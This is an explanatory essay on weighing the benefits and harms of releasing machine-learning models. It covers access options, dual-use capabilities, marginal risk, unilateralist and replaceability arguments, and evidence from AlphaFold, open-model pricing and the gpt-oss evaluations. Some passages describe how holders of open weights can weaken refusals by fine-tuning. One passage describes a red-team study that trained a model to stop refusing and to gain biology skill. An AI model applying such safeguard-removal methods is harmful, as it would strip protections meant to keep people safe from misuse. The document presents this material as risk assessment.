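# Balancing beneficial and harmful applications when deciding whether to release a machine-learning model

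## Release options and what a developer has to weigh

Releasing a machine-learning model means making it available to people outside the organisation that built it, whether through a website, a paid service or a downloadable file. The developer has to decide who may use the model, in what form and when. This is difficult because most capable models can help some people and harm others, and because competitors may offer something similar even if the developer withholds its own model. An early case was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI built in 2019. According to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the company released four successively larger versions over nine months while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Restricting access in some way has since become common among leading developers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)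 reports that OpenAI gives only vetted researchers, governments and companies unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking capabilities, and that Anthropic has a similar policy.

### What there is to release

In practice, a trained model is a large file of numbers. Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. The numbers, called weights, set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, software runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. A second round of training then fits the model to its intended use and often teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas copying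 the finished file costs almost nothing.

Safeguards against misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, include refusals and filters. Refusals are built into the model's weights, while filters are separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and can weaken the refusals with a little extra training, known as fine-tuning. Much of the difference between forms of release therefore depends on who has the weights.

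### From withholding to open weights

Solaiman describes six levels of access between fully closed and fully open, and Bengio and colleagues list seven. Five are enough for weighing benefits against harms. The table shows what a developer can still do after choosing each one.

| Option | Monitor use | Change safeguards | Ban a user | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Only its own staff use it | Yes | No outside users | Nothing to withdraw |
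| Hosted access for selected partners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted access for all | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights with safeguards | No | Only in new versions, which users can ignore | No | No |
| Open weights without safeguards | No | Only in new versions, which users can ignore | No | No |

Withholding a finished model means giving no outsider access to it. This is the strictest form of restriction, meaning any limit on who may use a model or for what. The developer keeps every option, including a later release, but nobody else can use the model or check the developer's claims about it. A withheld model is still not perfectly safe, because someone may steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

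Access for selected partners is the next step. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, the company gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and the partners were to use it to fix those in their own software. A period in which selected defenders have a model before its wider release is a defender-first window. The developer knows who every user is and can cut any of them off, but everyone without an invitation loses out, including small firms and independent researchers who might have made good use of the model. Anthropic has since loosened the arrangement, and from October security teams could apply for one of three levels of access.

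This control lasts only while the weights stay with the developer. Partners who receive the weights can pass them on, and Solaiman points out that the developer cannot fully know whether they do. Leaks can also disrupt a cautious release plan. Stability AI, a British company, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

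With hosted access, the model stays on machines the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. In June 2026, Anthropic used hosted access to release one model in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, whose filters send most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Existing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic has kept both versions through two upgrades. As of November, anyone can use Fable, and organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

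A developer can completely withdraw a hosted model, as Anthropic did three days after the June launch. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable a greeting about once a minute, and according to its log, the replies stopped at 9:59 that evening, less than five hours after the order arrived. Fable came back on 1 July with an extra filter, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the new filter flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

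The developer's power to intervene therefore has disadvantages for users. People who had built their work around Fable lost it for almost three weeks and got back a slightly different product. Users also give up some privacy, because Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* reports that this was still the default in November, with a trial option that leaves the data on the customer's own systems. In return, users need no special hardware and pay by the amount of text, at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million received.

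When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that users who run a model themselves can keep sensitive data on their own systems, control when the version changes, and adapt the model without limits. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers can study how the model works and test it for weaknesses, and that people can adapt it to needs the developer never served, such as a language with few speakers. Running a large model can still be expensive. The largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models needed at least eight specialised chips, which Solaiman and colleagues priced at about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Much smaller models run on a personal computer, and other companies will host an open model for a fee.

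Safeguards on an open-weight model hinder casual users more than determined ones. Websites that distribute models can take down a copy stripped of its refusals, but a determined user will find another or make one. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more robust, because an attacker then has less to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. A developer who discovers a danger after release cannot undo the release, which is one reason to wait.

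A developer can also publish weights without safeguards. This gives researchers access to the raw model and spares ordinary users mistaken refusals. The extra danger comes from opportunistic attackers, who misuse a model only if doing so takes little money or effort, and who might have given up if they had faced safeguards. Sophisticated attackers, meaning states, criminal groups or firms with the means to get round restrictions, would have removed the safeguards anyway.

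### Why good and bad uses come together

Developers face most of these choices because they usually cannot build models that are useful only to well-meaning people. In software security, for example, an engineer has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often writes an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of the flaw, to show that it is serious. A model that helps with these two steps can also help an attacker, who finds a flaw and writes an exploit in the same way but then runs the exploit against someone else's computer.

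Mythos Preview is good at both shared steps. Anthropic reported that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an outsider crash any machine running it. In the video software FFmpeg, it found a 16-year-old mistake in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take full control of a machine. The maintainers of all three have since repaired the flaws. In a May 2026 update to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Mozilla had fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. These are the company's own figures, but even a much smaller number would matter, because each flaw can be repaired or used to break in, depending on who finds it.

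An attacker can use an exploit at once, whereas a defender gains nothing from discovering a flaw until somebody has written a fix and users have installed it. The maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had by then reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

This pattern predates these models and extends beyond security. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, call it the conflation problem, in which a research field's goal may itself be a weapon once achieved. Software that holds a convincing conversation can support people or manipulate them in large numbers. Software that clones a voice can translate a speaker's words or help a scammer pose as a relative on the phone.

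Some models lean much more clearly toward benefit or harm. A model adapted to write up a doctor's notes may make mistakes, but a criminal would gain little from it. In contrast, it is hard to name a good use for apps that produce fake sexual images of real people without their consent, which Solaiman and colleagues say have been used as a weapon both by minors and against them. Yet such an app is typically a simple interface on top of a general image generator, which has plenty of innocent uses. The balance of good and bad therefore depends on what a developer releases, as well as on what the underlying model can do. For example, Fable and Mythos share one set of weights but offer very different things to someone trying to break into computer systems.

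### Weighing effects against what would happen otherwise

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure doesn't show that at least 95% of use is harmless or that releasing the model is a good idea. It isn't a count of harmful uses, since the company had deliberately set the filters to catch many innocent requests. Even a perfect count would give an hour spent tidying a spreadsheet the same weight as an hour spent breaking into a hospital's network, though one rare use can outweigh thousands of common ones. Under Anthropic's written guidelines, Claude should weigh the values at stake in most cases but never give serious help with a biological weapon, however many good answers might be weighed against that harm.

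A developer has to weigh both the size of the benefits and harms and how much the decision changes them. This counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens after the decision and what would have happened without it. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people each gain $20 from a new model and one person uses it to do $1 million of damage. Good uses outnumber bad ones by 10,000 to one, but the release does $800,000 more harm than good. Now suppose everyone uses the model in the same way, but the attacker would have had a nine-in-ten chance of doing the same damage with another tool. The release then adds only $100,000 of expected harm, against $200,000 of benefit, and looks worthwhile. But if an older model would have given each honest user $15 of their $20, the release adds only $50,000 of benefit and is a mistake.

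A substitute is another model or tool that gives a user the same capability for the purpose in question. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues think marginal risk is reasonable to assess but hard to estimate, and they warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptably small amount, can raise the total considerably. The comparison also has to be with a realistic alternative. A developer considering publishing weights should ask what they would add to hosted access, which might already provide most of the benefit, as well as to a world without the model.

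Time also complicates the comparison, because a substitute that does not exist today may exist in six months. A developer's restraint can keep a capability scarce only until others obtain a substitute. Anthropic expected this lead time to be short for Mythos Preview, and wrote in its May update that many companies would soon have models as capable. In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone described the same difficulty as the defector problem, in which some researchers may agree to hold back, only for others to go ahead and gain an advantage.

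It is a short step from here to the general claim that releasing a broadly beneficial model easily does good, while withholding a model with many harmful uses seldom achieves much because others soon supply the same capability. No single author puts it in quite this form. Is the claim true, and if only for some models, which ones?

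## The argument that releasing helps easily and restricting rarely does

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One developer's release is enough to deliver a model's benefits.
2. Restriction prevents harm only while every other developer able to supply the capability also holds back.
3. At least one of them will not hold back.
4. A developer's effort therefore goes further on releasing good models than on restricting harmful ones.

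The philosopher Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, describes software and knowledge about algorithms as non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Because extra users cost little, a developer with a useful model can start helping people without any competitor's cooperation. Release is not always enough, though. Bostrom notes that free software helps only people with the hardware and skill to use it. He also cites an economic model in which a philanthropic developer's gifts can discourage so much commercial research that growth and welfare fall. Even so, he expects the near-term effects of openness to be mostly good. He worries more about the longer term, when sharing research could make the race between developers closer and tempt them to cut corners on safety.

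The premises about restriction restate the defector problem, which Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) give in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* as one reason to doubt that restricted release works. The clearest statement of this view came from people who set out to copy a model its developer was withholding.

### EleutherAI's case for releasing a model like GPT-3

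In 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, but gave outsiders access to the model only through a hosted service. EleutherAI, an online volunteer group, decided to build a similar model and release the weights. The group argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release happened the moment the paper came out. The paper had shown that a developer could get a far more capable model by spending more money on a known design, and after that, little could stop a well-funded organisation from doing the same. EleutherAI listed six comparable projects that were already publicly known, and cited an OpenAI estimate that imitators were about six months behind at best. The group also reasoned that if volunteers with donated computing time could build such a model, almost anyone could.

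The argument also depends on EleutherAI's expectation that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause more than 99% of the damage from technologies like this one. If those few can afford to copy GPT-3 from the paper, withholding the weights prevents less than 1% of the damage. It also shuts out every researcher and small company that can't afford to build its own model. The group concluded that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was futile.

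Both percentages are judgements, and the group offered no measurements for either. The inference also depends on the worst actors being rich and skilled. A government running a disinformation campaign fits that description, but somebody who wants to hurt a lot of people may have neither money nor expertise.

It is also hard to reproduce a model from a paper. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, accept that a detailed paper could be as useful as the model itself to a group with enough resources. But they add that in practice a paper is not enough to reproduce a model fully, and they cite the logbook Meta kept of its own attempt. The progress of EleutherAI's volunteers suggests the same. According to the group's 2023 retrospective, *The View from 30,000 Feet*, its largest model came out in February 2022. It was then the largest open model of its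 type, but with 20 billion weights it was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, had started from similar facts but remained undecided. He agreed that showing something is possible is often the hard part. The previous model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so he assumed that copying it would take 80 chips for a month. He estimated that renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A foreign power trying to sway an election could easily pay that, but many small organisations could not. Howard still saw some value in withholding the model, because he expected replication to take at least a couple of months and welcomed the delay.

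EleutherAI also wanted safety researchers to have the weights of a large model, because some of the abilities worth studying seemed to appear only at that size. It was confident that models of this size could not cause a catastrophe, since GPT-3 had not caused one. That confidence relied on experience from OpenAI's more cautious release.

The volunteers said they would withhold a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might be capable of. This exception is consistent with the rest of their reasoning, since a model far ahead of all others has no substitute. Restricting it is therefore not futile in the way that restricting a copy of GPT-3 would be.

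### What a delay is worth

If others will soon supply an equivalent model, the decision to release affects outcomes only until they do. Suppose a model does b units of good and h units of harm in each month that people can use it, and a full substitute will arrive after T months whatever the developer decides. If the developer releases the model now, the world gets a net benefit of b − h every month from today. If the developer withholds it, the world gets nothing for T months and then b − h a month from the substitute. The two cases differ only in the first T months, so the release is worth (b − h)T.

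With b = 10, h = 4 and T = 6, releasing the model gains 36 units. With b = 4 and h = 10, releasing it loses 36, so withholding it gains 36. Shortening the delay T to one month reduces both gains to 6, and a substitute that already exists reduces both to zero. The expectation that a similar model will be out soon anyway therefore weakens the case for releasing a good model as much as the case for withholding a bad one, and replaceability alone gives no reason to favour release over restriction.

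The balance changes if attackers and honest users would wait different lengths of time for a substitute. The value of releasing is then b times the honest users' wait minus h times the attackers' wait. If honest users would wait six months for a substitute for the harmful model (b = 4, h = 10) but attackers only one, releasing it now does 24 units of good and 10 of harm, for a gain of 14. EleutherAI's argument depends on something like this, with the most dangerous actors getting their own version long before everyone else. If most attackers would wait as long as honest users, releasing the model results in a loss of 36, as before.

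The formula also leaves out anything that outlasts the delay. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that withholding a release can give people time to build defences, as often happens in computer security. If six months of preparation prevented 50 units of later harm, withholding even the mostly beneficial model would give up 36 units, for a net gain of 14. Early release can also have lasting effects. EleutherAI hoped that research on open models would come in time to make later, more dangerous ones safer. Howard feared that withholding GPT-2 would leave the public with fewer tools for detecting and countering machine-written propaganda.

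### Why restraint needs everyone

One release is enough to make a capability available, whether the results are good or bad. Suppose ten developers can build the same harmful model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that to 90%, each developer would need about a 99% chance of holding back. If the model is beneficial and each developer has only a 10% chance of releasing it, the same arithmetic gives about a 65% chance that at least one will.

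The delay is also shorter when there are more rivals. If ten rivals could each release a substitute at any time, and each would take five years on average, the first substitute would arrive after about six months on average.

These calculations assume that developers decide independently, but they watch one another, face many of the same laws and compete for the same customers. If all ten followed one rule that had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that they would all hold back would be 90% instead of 35%, so norms and agreements could matter a great deal.

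Economists have studied both situations as problems of supplying public goods, which everyone can share, such as flood protection. The usual theory assumes that the supply of such a good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) considers two other rules. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when many laboratories look for a vaccine and only one needs to succeed. A weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, as when an island is only as safe as its lowest dike. Access to a useful model is close to a best-shot good, while keeping a dangerous capability scarce is close to a weakest-link good.

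Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less than in the usual case for weakest-link goods, even though everybody has to do their part, and by more for best-shot goods. A landowner who neglects a dike floods the whole island, including the landowner's own fields, and so has a strong reason to keep up with the neighbours. A laboratory that expects another to find the vaccine can leave the work to it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory with people making real choices in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it. On this evidence, restraint may be easier to achieve than the ten-developer example suggests, and good releases may be harder.

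The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a developer that releases a harmful model may collect the revenue while strangers suffer most of the damage. Unlike the careless landowner, a developer in that position has little reason to hold back just because everyone else does. The prediction that someone will release a harmful model is therefore most plausible when releasing it is profitable. A company that can charge for hosted access also has a reason to release a beneficial model, even if a competitor might do the same. Developers are most tempted to leave the work to others when a model would help people who can't pay.

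Restraint can also fail among developers who care only about the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider N agents who can each take an action whose true value, V, is the same whoever takes it. Each agent estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

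When V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent makes the mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. This happens because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, even though no agent in the model is selfish or leans towards optimism in general. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. A landowner named Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm and brought in a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

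There is no such problem with good actions. A few agents may be too cautious, but somebody will probably go ahead, and that is the right result. The model therefore gives formal support to part of the original claim: a group of well-meaning developers will release most good models and will also release too many bad ones. (The bias reverses when any one agent can block an action, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, but a developer normally has no veto over its rivals.)

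Bostrom and colleagues nevertheless warn against acting alone. An agent should estimate the action's value on the assumption that everyone else's estimate is lower, because the agent's choice makes a difference only in that case. If good and bad actions are equally common and errors are as large as the typical difference in true value, they calculate that two agents do best when each acts only on an estimate above 0.54, and four do best with a threshold of 1. The agents can also pool their information, vote or defer to existing laws. A developer should suspect that its own view is too optimistic if it finds that every capable rival has examined a similar model and withheld it.

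Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, which is that dissenters acting alone have often brought about what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession to defend unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies discouraged independent action so heavily that some overconfidence may have been a useful correction. They suspect that the curse is more dangerous in modern science, because it rewards originality. That seems plausible for machine learning, where a striking release can make a developer's reputation.

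### Credit for a release that others would have made

The argument's premises are about what a group of developers will do, but its conclusion is about what one developer can achieve. Getting one of ten developers to release a model is easier than getting all ten to refuse. However, one developer doesn't necessarily accomplish more by releasing than by refusing, because either decision affects availability only if none of the others releases the model.

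In the example of the harmful model, the other nine developers all hold back with a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%, so the tenth developer's refusal makes a difference 39% of the time. Now take a beneficial model that each of the nine has an even chance of releasing. All nine will hold back only about once in 500 cases, so the tenth developer's release hardly ever matters. If the harmful model would do 36 units of net harm and the beneficial one 36 units of net good, refusing prevents about 14 units of harm on average, while releasing adds about 0.07 units of good. A release adds less on average when others are more likely to supply the same benefit. The conclusion that effort achieves more when spent on releasing good models therefore does not follow from the premises, and it is false in this example.

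MacAskill (2013) makes the same point about jobs in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. In his example, a charity worker saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the next candidate would have saved nine, so her taking the job saves one extra life a week.

A good reply from people who favour release is that a developer can look for benefits that nobody else is about to supply. Releasing a popular chatbot with b = 10 and h = 4 is worth only 6 units if a rival will publish its equal next month. A modest model for a language with few speakers might have b = 3 and h = 1. If nobody else would build one for four years, releasing it is worth 2 units a month for 48 months, or 96 units, which is sixteen times as much as the chatbot even though it does less good each month.

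A form of access may also be neglected, and EleutherAI's project is better understood as supplying one than as an example of the general claim. Outsiders could already use GPT-3 as a hosted service, but they could not examine its weights. By 2023, many more organisations wanted to train and release large models, so EleutherAI felt free to concentrate on the research for which it had originally wanted them, including work on how they function internally.

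A developer looking for neglected models still has to ask why others have neglected them. Usually the idea is unprofitable, or nobody has thought of it. A translation tool for a small language, for example, is probably unavailable because it would lose money. But a system for designing viruses may be unavailable because everyone who could release it has seen the danger. If several companies have built a similar model and decided that it was too dangerous to release, the warning from Bostrom and colleagues fully applies.

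### Whether "someone else will" excuses the developer

Many people would object to this way of thinking because "if I don't do it, someone else will" sounds like an excuse. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 English paper, considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did such research, but points out, correctly, that another scientist would take the job. Glover observes that a hired killer could say the same. Yet he finds the reasoning hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he does. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College course summary of the paper, Glover holds that an action that truly makes no difference is not wrong.

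Glover's main answer is that an action almost always makes some difference. A scientist who refuses the job could do something useful instead. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues a little, and it lets the scientist criticise weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. Such effects can grow as other people respond. When people see others selling a currency, they sell too, and the price falls further. One company's release might likewise persuade its rivals that waiting is too risky, in which case T is partly a result of the company's own decision.

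Very small harms also count. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit believes he has hurt nobody, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm. Developers could make the same mistake if each treated a small addition to the total risk as zero. The example doesn't cover a release that adds no risk because a full substitute is already available. Glover compares such cases to voting in an election when the result is certain.

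Glover doubts that it helps to ask what would happen if everyone behaved this way. Once the question includes all the relevant facts, it becomes "what if everyone did this whenever someone else would do it anyway?", and the answer is the same as for one person.

A harder case arises when several developers release the same harmful model at once. If ten do so, each can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused the same harm without them. Measured against what would have happened anyway, each developer's effect is zero, although together they caused all the harm. In *Reply to Nigel Dower*, Attfield credits the philosopher Derek Parfit with one answer, that an action can be wrong because of the set of actions it belongs to. This explains why all ten deserve blame and why they should agree to stop. It gives less guidance to a developer who can't influence the other nine, since refusing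 alone would not reduce the harm.

Another objection to this argument is that releasing can be unfair to those who hold back. According to Glover, someone who stops helping to push a car treats the others unfairly because they have to push harder, whereas someone who doesn't vote makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College replies that people who care about fairness think it matters even when nobody bears an extra burden. In many cases developers don't need to settle that dispute, because a company that releases its model may take customers from those that held back, which makes their restraint more expensive.

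Some people would refuse to take part in the harm whatever the consequences. Glover names this attitude after the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to rule the world, but not with his help. Glover admires people who live by this principle but warns that their refusal may harm others. For example, a company might be able to draw users away from a rival's unprotected model by releasing a similar one with good safeguards. If it refused because it considered the business immoral, more people would get hurt.

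MacAskill goes further and argues that it can be right to take a morally dubious job if somebody worse would otherwise take it. His example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than another owner would have and used his earnings to save 1,200 Jews. The reasoning is easiest to accept when nobody is worse off than they would have been with the replacement. If the choice changes who gets hurt, MacAskill thinks the benefit should be well above the harm, even when the harm is only a side effect. He notes that bombing a factory in wartime does not seem right if it kills 100 civilians to save 101 others.

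Releasing a harmful model before rivals do seldom meets the easier condition. If a substitute is six months away, some people will suffer attacks in those months that would not otherwise have happened. If those attacks cause 10 units of harm a month, the developer has added 60 units by the time a rival releases a substitute, and the rival's release does not excuse that harm.

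## Measuring the benefits and harms a release adds

To apply this reasoning to a real model, a developer has to estimate what people will gain and lose because of the release, using the same standard for both. A company may count every satisfied user as a benefit, including those who would have been just as happy with a rival's product, but dismiss misuse because criminals already have other tools. A critic may blame the model for every crime that involves it but insist that honest users could have managed without it.

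To estimate the effects of a release fairly, an evaluator applies the counterfactual test to both benefits and harms, and to each step towards a more open release. Suppose that, compared with withholding a model, hosted access would bring 80 units of benefit and 10 of harm, while open weights would bring 100 and 40. Both options are better than withholding the model, but hosted access has a net benefit of 70 and open weights only 60. Moving from hosted access to open weights would add 20 units of benefit and 30 of harm.

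### What releases have added for honest users

Some of the best evidence of benefits comes from AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape in minutes. Working out one shape by experiment can take several years and hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google DeepMind, which built AlphaFold.

The research organisation Innovation Growth Lab (2025) compared work that used AlphaFold 2 with other research on protein structure and with work that used other prominent new methods. Researchers with links to AlphaFold 2 published 2.5% more papers and laboratories 5.1% more, about the same as for the other new methods. The difference was larger in experimental work. Google DeepMind (2025) reports from the same analysis that AlphaFold 2 users submitted over 40% more new protein structures, and that these were more likely to differ from known structures.

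The analysis covered 5 million publications, patents and protein structures, but it measured associations, and laboratories that adopt a new tool may already have been more productive. Google DeepMind supported the work, although Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and the report. The comparison with other new methods matters because biologists might have adopted one of those instead and published just as much. In that case, AlphaFold added few papers, though it may still have changed which proteins they studied.

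More than 2 million researchers use AlphaFold's free online database to look up predictions the model has already made. They don't need the weights or hosted access to the model. A developer could withhold a model and still provide this kind of benefit by publishing its useful results and leaving out any dangerous ones.

Other scientists need to run the model themselves, and having the weights does not always make that easy. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) examines how AlphaFold affected cooperation between structural biologists and computer scientists. The effect weakened between 2022 and 2024, which the paper attributes to tutorials, simpler tools and a web-based version, AlphaFold 3, making expert help less necessary. If that is right, hosted access brought in biologists whom the weights alone had not reached. Wide access also seems to have narrowed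 the gap between institutions. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that AlphaFold raised lower-ranked universities' share of papers in top journals. Free hosted access alone might have had the same effect.

Lower prices are easier to trace to open weights. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a website that passes users' requests to models from many companies. MIT Sloan reports that from May to September 2025, closed models, whose weights are not public, handled close to 80% of the text and took nearly 96% of the revenue. Users therefore paid about six times as much for closed models as for open ones for the same amount of text. Some of that difference presumably reflects quality, but Nagle and Yue argue that quality alone does not explain why closed models dominate. MIT Sloan puts the savings buyers missed at 70%, and the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden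 Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* puts them in the billions of dollars.

Buyers could have made these savings, but most had not yet done so. Many seem to have switched to open models since. The investor Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models handled 69.1% of the text in a later snapshot of OpenRouter. However, OpenRouter accounted for only about 1% of world spending on running models in 2025, and it attracts people who like to switch between models.

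OpenRouter's customers get these savings by using hosted models rather than running their own. The savings still come partly from open weights, because any company can host an open model and compete on price. The developer of a closed model could offer similar savings, but it could also raise the price again later.

The benefits to safety research are harder to measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that several kinds of safety and security research need the weights. For example, a researcher without the weights cannot repeat an old experiment if the developer has retired the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that security testers can attack an open model with the same tools that real attackers use. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind that framework,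 publishes open-weight models.

Neither work measures how much this research has improved safety. Some of the research would also happen without open weights, because outsiders can test how a hosted model behaves and the developer's own staff can study its internal workings. Open weights let independent researchers examine those workings and check the developer's claims. However, Kapoor and colleagues point out that tracing a model's biases to their source also requires the training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep private.

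### The marginal-risk framework

For the harms, Kapoor and colleagues propose a framework of six steps, which they adapted from the way computer-security engineers work out who might attack a system and how:

1. **Threat:** name the misuse, the people who might commit it and the resources they have.
2. **Existing risk:** find out how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. **Existing defences:** find out what already prevents or limits it, including technology and laws.
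4. **Added risk:** estimate how much harm open models add, compared with older tools or with closed models.
5. **Ease of defence:** consider whether people could strengthen the defences in response, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions:** state what the estimate takes for granted and what could change it.

Releasing a language model that can write convincing scam emails adds risk only through the extra messages that get past spam filters and fool somebody. Scammers already write their own emails, and filters block many of them regardless of who or what wrote them. Companies could use language models to improve the filters, and an analyst who expects little added harm is assuming that they will do so quickly enough.

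Skipping the comparison can lead to a very different conclusion. In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that open models could supply information about making pandemic pathogens, and recommended keeping model weights from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the MIT researchers had not checked what the same people could have found online. The research institute RAND and OpenAI each made that comparison, and neither found that people with language models did significantly better than people with only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven published analyses of misuse and judged six incomplete. By January 2025, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by this kind of comparison.

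An assessment of marginal risk can go out of date quickly. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, partly because they knew of no attacker who had used one successfully. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview was finding serious flaws in widely used software. Anyone planning to publish the weights of a similar model would have to assess the marginal risk again.

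Kapoor and colleagues say that the framework also does not weigh added risk against added benefit or consider the downsides of not releasing a model. It cannot address harms that nobody has thought of.

### Biology

In biology, developers worry most that a model will help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Much of the information is already in textbooks and scientific papers, and other language models can explain it. The main obstacle is the difficulty of the work, which requires equipment, materials and practical skills that people usually learn from experts. A developer therefore needs to know how much of this difficulty a new model would remove.

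OpenAI had to make such an estimate in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach the level of risk it calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology.

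In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked an open-weight model themselves to estimate how much harm it could do. They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it on biology problems, such as finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory procedures, and taught it to make better use of a web browser.

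The team compared the retrained model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The retrained model beat o3 on only one of four biology tests, by one point. It generally did better than three leading open models from Chinese developers, but often not by much. Its clearest lead over them was on a test of working out why an experiment had failed. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more tests, on which the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

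Most of these tests compared the retrained gpt-oss with models that had no similar training. When the team tested, without a browser, the version it planned to release, another open model usually did as well or nearly as well. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to what open models can do in biology but would not significantly advance it, and it published the weights.

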